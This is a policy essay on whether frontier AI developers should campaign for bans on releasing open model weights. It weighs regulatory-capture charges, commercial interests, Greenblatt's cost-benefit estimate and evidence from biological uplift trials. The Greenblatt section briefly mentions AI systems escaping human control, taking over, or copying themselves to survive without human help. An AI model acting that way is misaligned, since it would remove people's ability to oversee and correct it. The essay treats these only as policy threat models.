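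Hugging Face would have a harder job because it could not run an uplift trial for each new model. It hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, as Özcan and colleagues report. It could ask uploaders which model they started from, how much training they added and whether they used biological data. It could also look up the original model in a public register and refer doubtful cases to the regulator.

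Some uploaders would lie, and the site would not catch all of them. If the law punished the site heavily for every mistake, the site would have good reason to reject any model of unclear origin, including a harmless one from a student who filled in the form badly.

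## Should frontier developers campaign for such a rule?

Frontier developers could be the wrong people to lead a campaign for a ban on publishing model weights, even if they are right that the public needs one. Their tests can reveal a danger before anyone else knows of it, which is a good reason to publish the test results. Lobbying for the ban is harder to defend, because a company that never publishes weights would give up nothing and might face fewer low-priced competitors.

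### What developers know first, and what they can't do alone

A developer can test a model for months before release, and often nobody else sees the results. If a trial shows that a model could help a novice make a virus, lawmakers need to know early. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story from November 30, 2026, reports Amodei's estimate that American companies usually stay within a few months of one another and that Chinese models seldom trail American ones by more than six to 12 months. Even if lawmakers heard about the trial immediately, they might have less than a year before somebody could publish an equivalent model.

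A developer also can't solve the problem by restraining only itself. Suppose the company with the biotechnology tutor sees novices' scores double in its trial and decides to keep the weights private. Four months later, a competitor publishes the weights of an equally good tutor. The company's caution has delayed the public release of such a tutor by four months, and only a rule that also binds the competitor could delay it longer.

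Frontier developers learn early what their models can do. That is a reason to share their test results, and they can do so without a law. Only the problem of other developers releasing open-weight models above the threshold is a reason to campaign for a law, and an American law would do little about the most likely competitor, which is in China.

Amodei has come close to asking for such a rule. In an essay published the same day as the Associated Press story, he called for blocking the training or deployment of models past certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. This would cover hosted models too, but like mandatory testing, it could in practice restrict open weights based on capability.

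### What they would gain

Such a rule would benefit frontier developers commercially. Closed American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese open-weight ones, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since its stock market debut on November 19, which raised $81 billion. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning that little stops their customers from leaving.

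A ban would affect Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Anthropic would lose no product because, as Masnick points out, it has never released an open-weight model. OpenAI has released gpt-oss and might want to release a stronger successor, which the ban could block.

Developers could also shape the tests. They know more than most officials about measuring dangerous capabilities, so lawmakers would probably ask them how to do it. A closed developer might recommend testing hosted models with their filters on and open-weight models with their refusals removed. This makes technical sense because it matches how an attacker would encounter each model. It would also help the developer's products pass while its competitors' failed, and an official could not tell the developer's motive from the recommendation.

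Testing also costs small companies proportionally more. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a startup can't. If a full review cost $2 million, that would be 20% of annual revenue for a startup earning $10 million a year and about 0.003% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in the summer.

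### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Critics of AI companies also use the term for an earlier step, when a company asks for rules that it can follow more easily than its competitors.

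In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups. In March 2026 he said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models. According to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026), he also suggested that the motive might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

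Sacks returned to the subject in August, calling the regulator that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

Then in September Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, with outside evaluators checking on them. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told them to stop pretending they needed evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". He wrote that if they insisted on their own regulations first, it would prove this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

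Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But his argument doesn't work against a rule on publishing weights, because Anthropic's own restraint can't stop Moonshot from publishing.

Amodei has answered the charge several times. In October 2025 he noted that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) says that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups, and that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are its customers. In July 2026 he conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect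 American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". In August he wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

The exemptions are good evidence against the charge about Anthropic's past proposals, but they would not help Anthropic defend a ban on publishing the weights of models above a capability threshold. Such a ban could not exempt small companies, because a virology model is just as dangerous if a startup with no revenue publishes it. It would also restrict only developers that want to publish weights. Anthropic would therefore be asking for a rule that restricts some of its smaller competitors but not Anthropic itself, which is what Sacks has accused it of doing.

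Regulation need not destroy competition. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although the large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison fits mandatory testing of all models better than a ban on releasing weights. Food inspectors visit every kind of restaurant, whereas the ban would be more like a rule against takeaway food that dine-in restaurants had lobbied for. The ban could still be justified if open-weight models were much more dangerous than closed ones, but the public would want to see evidence of that.

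### What a campaign could do to the safety case

People who suspect a company's motives may stop believing its warnings, including the accurate ones. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. His example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April as too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later the company released Fable, a version with safeguards. The release is consistent with the warning, since safeguards are supposed to make a dangerous model safe enough to offer, but a customer might understandably have thought the warning was an advertisement.

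Anthropic also warns far more often than OpenAI, its main competitor. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports a Financial Times word count of official statements, articles and social media posts by both companies and their chief executives. In 2026, about five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring about the June order that took its own best models offline. The word count doesn't establish that, and Axios attributes the order to a dispute over a particular vulnerability. If the critics are right, though, the warnings cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales from those models, which would be a reason to doubt that the warnings were marketing.

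A campaign against open weights would be riskier than a general warning, because many people already assume that closed developers attack open models for commercial reasons. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says that leaders of closed labs have increased suspicion of open models by calling their competitors inherently risky. If Anthropic led the campaign and a good trial later found little uplift, officials might ignore its next warning.

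### Who gains from open weights

The companies that oppose restrictions have interests as well. AI Central's *Cui Bono* and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* describe what some of them sell:

| Company or group | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the industry letter for open weights | Sells chips to companies that train or run models of either kind |
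| Microsoft | Signed the letter | Rents out the computing power that open-weight models need |
| Meta, Mistral | Signed | Build open-weight models |
| Palantir | Signed | Builds custom open-weight models with Nvidia for US government agencies |
| 179 startups | Sent the White House a separate letter | Depend on models that cost less than the leading closed ones |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Sells hosted models, and has published some weights |
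| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells hosted models only |

Free models can be very profitable for companies that sell what people need to run them. A hospital that downloads a model instead of renting Claude still has to buy chips or pay a cloud provider. Openness therefore does not necessarily take power away from large companies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn in the Wisconsin Law Review that technology giants can also use it to entrench their position.

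Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Anthropic was being hypocritical when it expressed fear of AI while raising billions to build it. It asked the same about Sacks, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests.

None of this shows which side is right. Suppose Anthropic paid for a trial in which novices scored 20 with a search engine and 42 with the altered tutor. If the trial was fair and the groups were large enough, the result would be as reliable as if a university had paid for it. A critic who distrusted Anthropic could look for mistakes in how it recruited people and graded their plans, but the fact that Anthropic sells a competing product would not show that it had made any.

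A company's interests matter more when outsiders can't check its evidence. It could run four trials and publish only the most alarming one, or the most reassuring one if it wanted to release a model. Readers should give less weight to an unpublished result from a company that benefits from it. The same caution applies to the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders, which they did not support by testing any model.

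A person can have both safety and commercial motives. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety", and called the timing of their requests for a slowdown very suspicious. The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive for warnings about biological attacks, because Amodei warned the Senate about them in July 2023, three years before Kimi K3. But Meta was already releasing Llama models by then, so closed developers had an open-weight competitor.

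### Greenblatt's argument for staying out of the fight

Someone with no commercial interest might still decide against campaigning. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, made this case in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). He was writing soon after Anthropic decided, as a precaution, to treat Claude Opus 4 as able to help amateurs make biological weapons. He considers open-weight models with this ability, and argues as follows:

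1. Publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such model was downloadable and closed ones had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people.
2. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for it, publication would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access to the same models would. He doubts that it would.
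3. But he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thinks that takeover and other dangers from AI would kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation.
4. Published weights let researchers outside the companies study safety by altering models and examining how they work. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both could reduce the larger danger.
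5. He thinks this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from biological weapons.

Greenblatt thinks people who worry most about AI takeover should not campaign against publishing open-weight models, because the models are popular and opposing them would be politically damaging. He does not conclude that people should campaign for publication either, which he calls "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit. By campaigning he means activities such as lobbying, writing opinion articles and organising employees, not simply saying that a release is bad.

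His estimate of deaths is rough. He says publication would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some chance of a much worse pandemic. He does stress that the worst cases account for much of the harm and that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

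The conclusion depends much more on the larger danger. Greenblatt does not calculate how much the extra safety research would have to achieve, but his figures allow an estimate. With 8 billion people alive, a 20% expected loss is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open publication would then save as many lives as it cost if it reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000. The required reduction grows if the larger danger is smaller:

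| Expected share of people killed by the larger dangers | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt's figure) | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 16,000 |
| 2% | 160 million | 1 part in 1,600 |
| 0.2% | 16 million | 1 part in 160 |
| 0.02% | 1.6 million | 1 part in 16 |

Thousands of outside researchers could plausibly reduce a danger by one part in 16,000, but it is much harder to believe that a year of published weights would reduce it by a sixteenth. So a reader who accepts the rest of the argument but thinks AI takeover very unlikely should reach the opposite conclusion about publication.

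The argument also fails if publishing weights makes the larger danger worse overall, however large that danger is. Greenblatt accepts that published weights could help outsiders build more capable systems, which he thinks is probably bad, but he expects the benefits to be larger. He also says the benefits would shrink a lot if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A developer that wanted a ban could therefore remove one of the main objections by first giving outside researchers better access to its own models.

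Readers of the post disputed both sides of the calculation. One objected that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a ban on only the most capable models would do little harm to safety research. Another reader replied that researchers had used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and predicted that they would move to larger ones. A different reader doubted that terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, because they rarely use the simpler methods already available. Greenblatt agreed that potential attackers are few, but thought a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his estimate. Others thought his 0.1% figure was too low, or worried about what North Korea could do with a near-frontier model that it could not have trained itself.

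Greenblatt expects publishing model weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons. Even then, he is unsure campaigning would be worthwhile, since companies and governments might not want to publish such models anyway. He also rejects campaigning early to set a precedent, because it would mean a large fight over a rule the campaigners did not much believe in.

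His estimates date from 2025, when he could compare publication with a world that had no such open-weight models. GLM-5.2 and several others may since have crossed the same threshold. If they have, a ban on the next American model would prevent only the deaths that model would add to those caused by existing ones. The ban would also hinder safety researchers less, since they can already study GLM-5.2.

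### A ban ahead of the evidence

The blogger 1a3orn objected in 2023 that policy researchers were recommending a ban before anyone had shown that it was necessary. *Propaganda or Science* (2023) examines a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which concluded that some highly capable models are too dangerous to open-source. 1a3orn followed every citation the paper gave on biological risk, and asked two questions of the evidence:

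- Does the model provide information that people can't easily get from textbooks, videos or the internet?
- Is missing information what stops people from making biological weapons, rather than something like materials or production?

The answer to both questions would have to be yes. 1a3orn argued that if information were only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model could remove only that 0.1%.

None of the citations established this. The best were statements by Anthropic, including Amodei's Senate testimony, but these gave the company's conclusions without the supporting data. The rest, in 1a3orn's account, depended on a single experiment without a control group. 1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy, which had funded most of the papers, of supporting research that would always reach the same answer. That accusation is about the funder's interests and adds nothing to the good criticism of the papers.

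The objection was right about the evidence available in 2023, but researchers have since run the kind of experiments that were missing then. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit on its core tasks, while the study of novices working at computers found a large benefit. Neither result is enough to answer the second question for a whole attack. Anyone campaigning for a ban today could cite these experiments but would have to admit that the laboratory result is inconclusive.

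1a3orn's complaint about private data still applies to much of what the companies know. That complaint doesn't justify waiting for proof in every case, because a published model can't be recalled if proof comes later. But a company that asks the public to accept a precaution should at least show the public the tests behind its concern.

### What developers could do instead

A developer could publish the full design of each uplift trial, the scores and the margin of error, while sharing dangerous details only with government scientists. It could promise in advance to release every trial's results, so that nobody would suspect it of publishing only the alarming ones. To get results that bear on a ban, it could have an independent laboratory run the same trials on its competitors' open-weight models. The published results would help lawmakers whether or not they wanted a ban.

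**Developers should fund independent evaluators.** In the autumn Anthropic let METR researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff. But Sacks says METR is too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and employees to be independent, and the Townhall column warns that the same donors would fund the experts advising any new agency. Whether or not the charge is fair to METR, a developer could avoid it by paying into a common fund and letting a public body choose the evaluators. Other companies, including ones that publish weights, could contribute too.

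Frontier developers should first support testing that binds themselves. A promise not to publish dangerous weights would not constrain Anthropic, because it doesn't publish weights. It would be more convincing for Anthropic to accept a regulator with the power to block its own hosted models before asking for limits on anyone else. In his November essay, Amodei moves in this direction by calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. The six-week delay is also a real commitment, though investors did not treat it as a sacrifice, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.

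Greenblatt recommends similar pressure on companies. He thinks people should criticise a developer that breaks its own safety policy, weakens it without a good public explanation or misleads people about its models. Such criticism applies to open and closed developers alike, and people can make it without first settling the argument about open weights.

**Developers should pay for defences.** Greenblatt thinks that better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on buyers, could remove most of the biological risk from models that help amateurs. He does not expect it to be enough once models can help with advanced weapons research. Money should not be the obstacle, since one percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale is $810 million and the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

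Screening DNA orders works only if every supplier does it, so a law may need to require it. A frontier developer that wants to campaign could start with that law. It would make an attack harder for people who have already downloaded GLM-5.2, and it would not take customers away from the developer's competitors.
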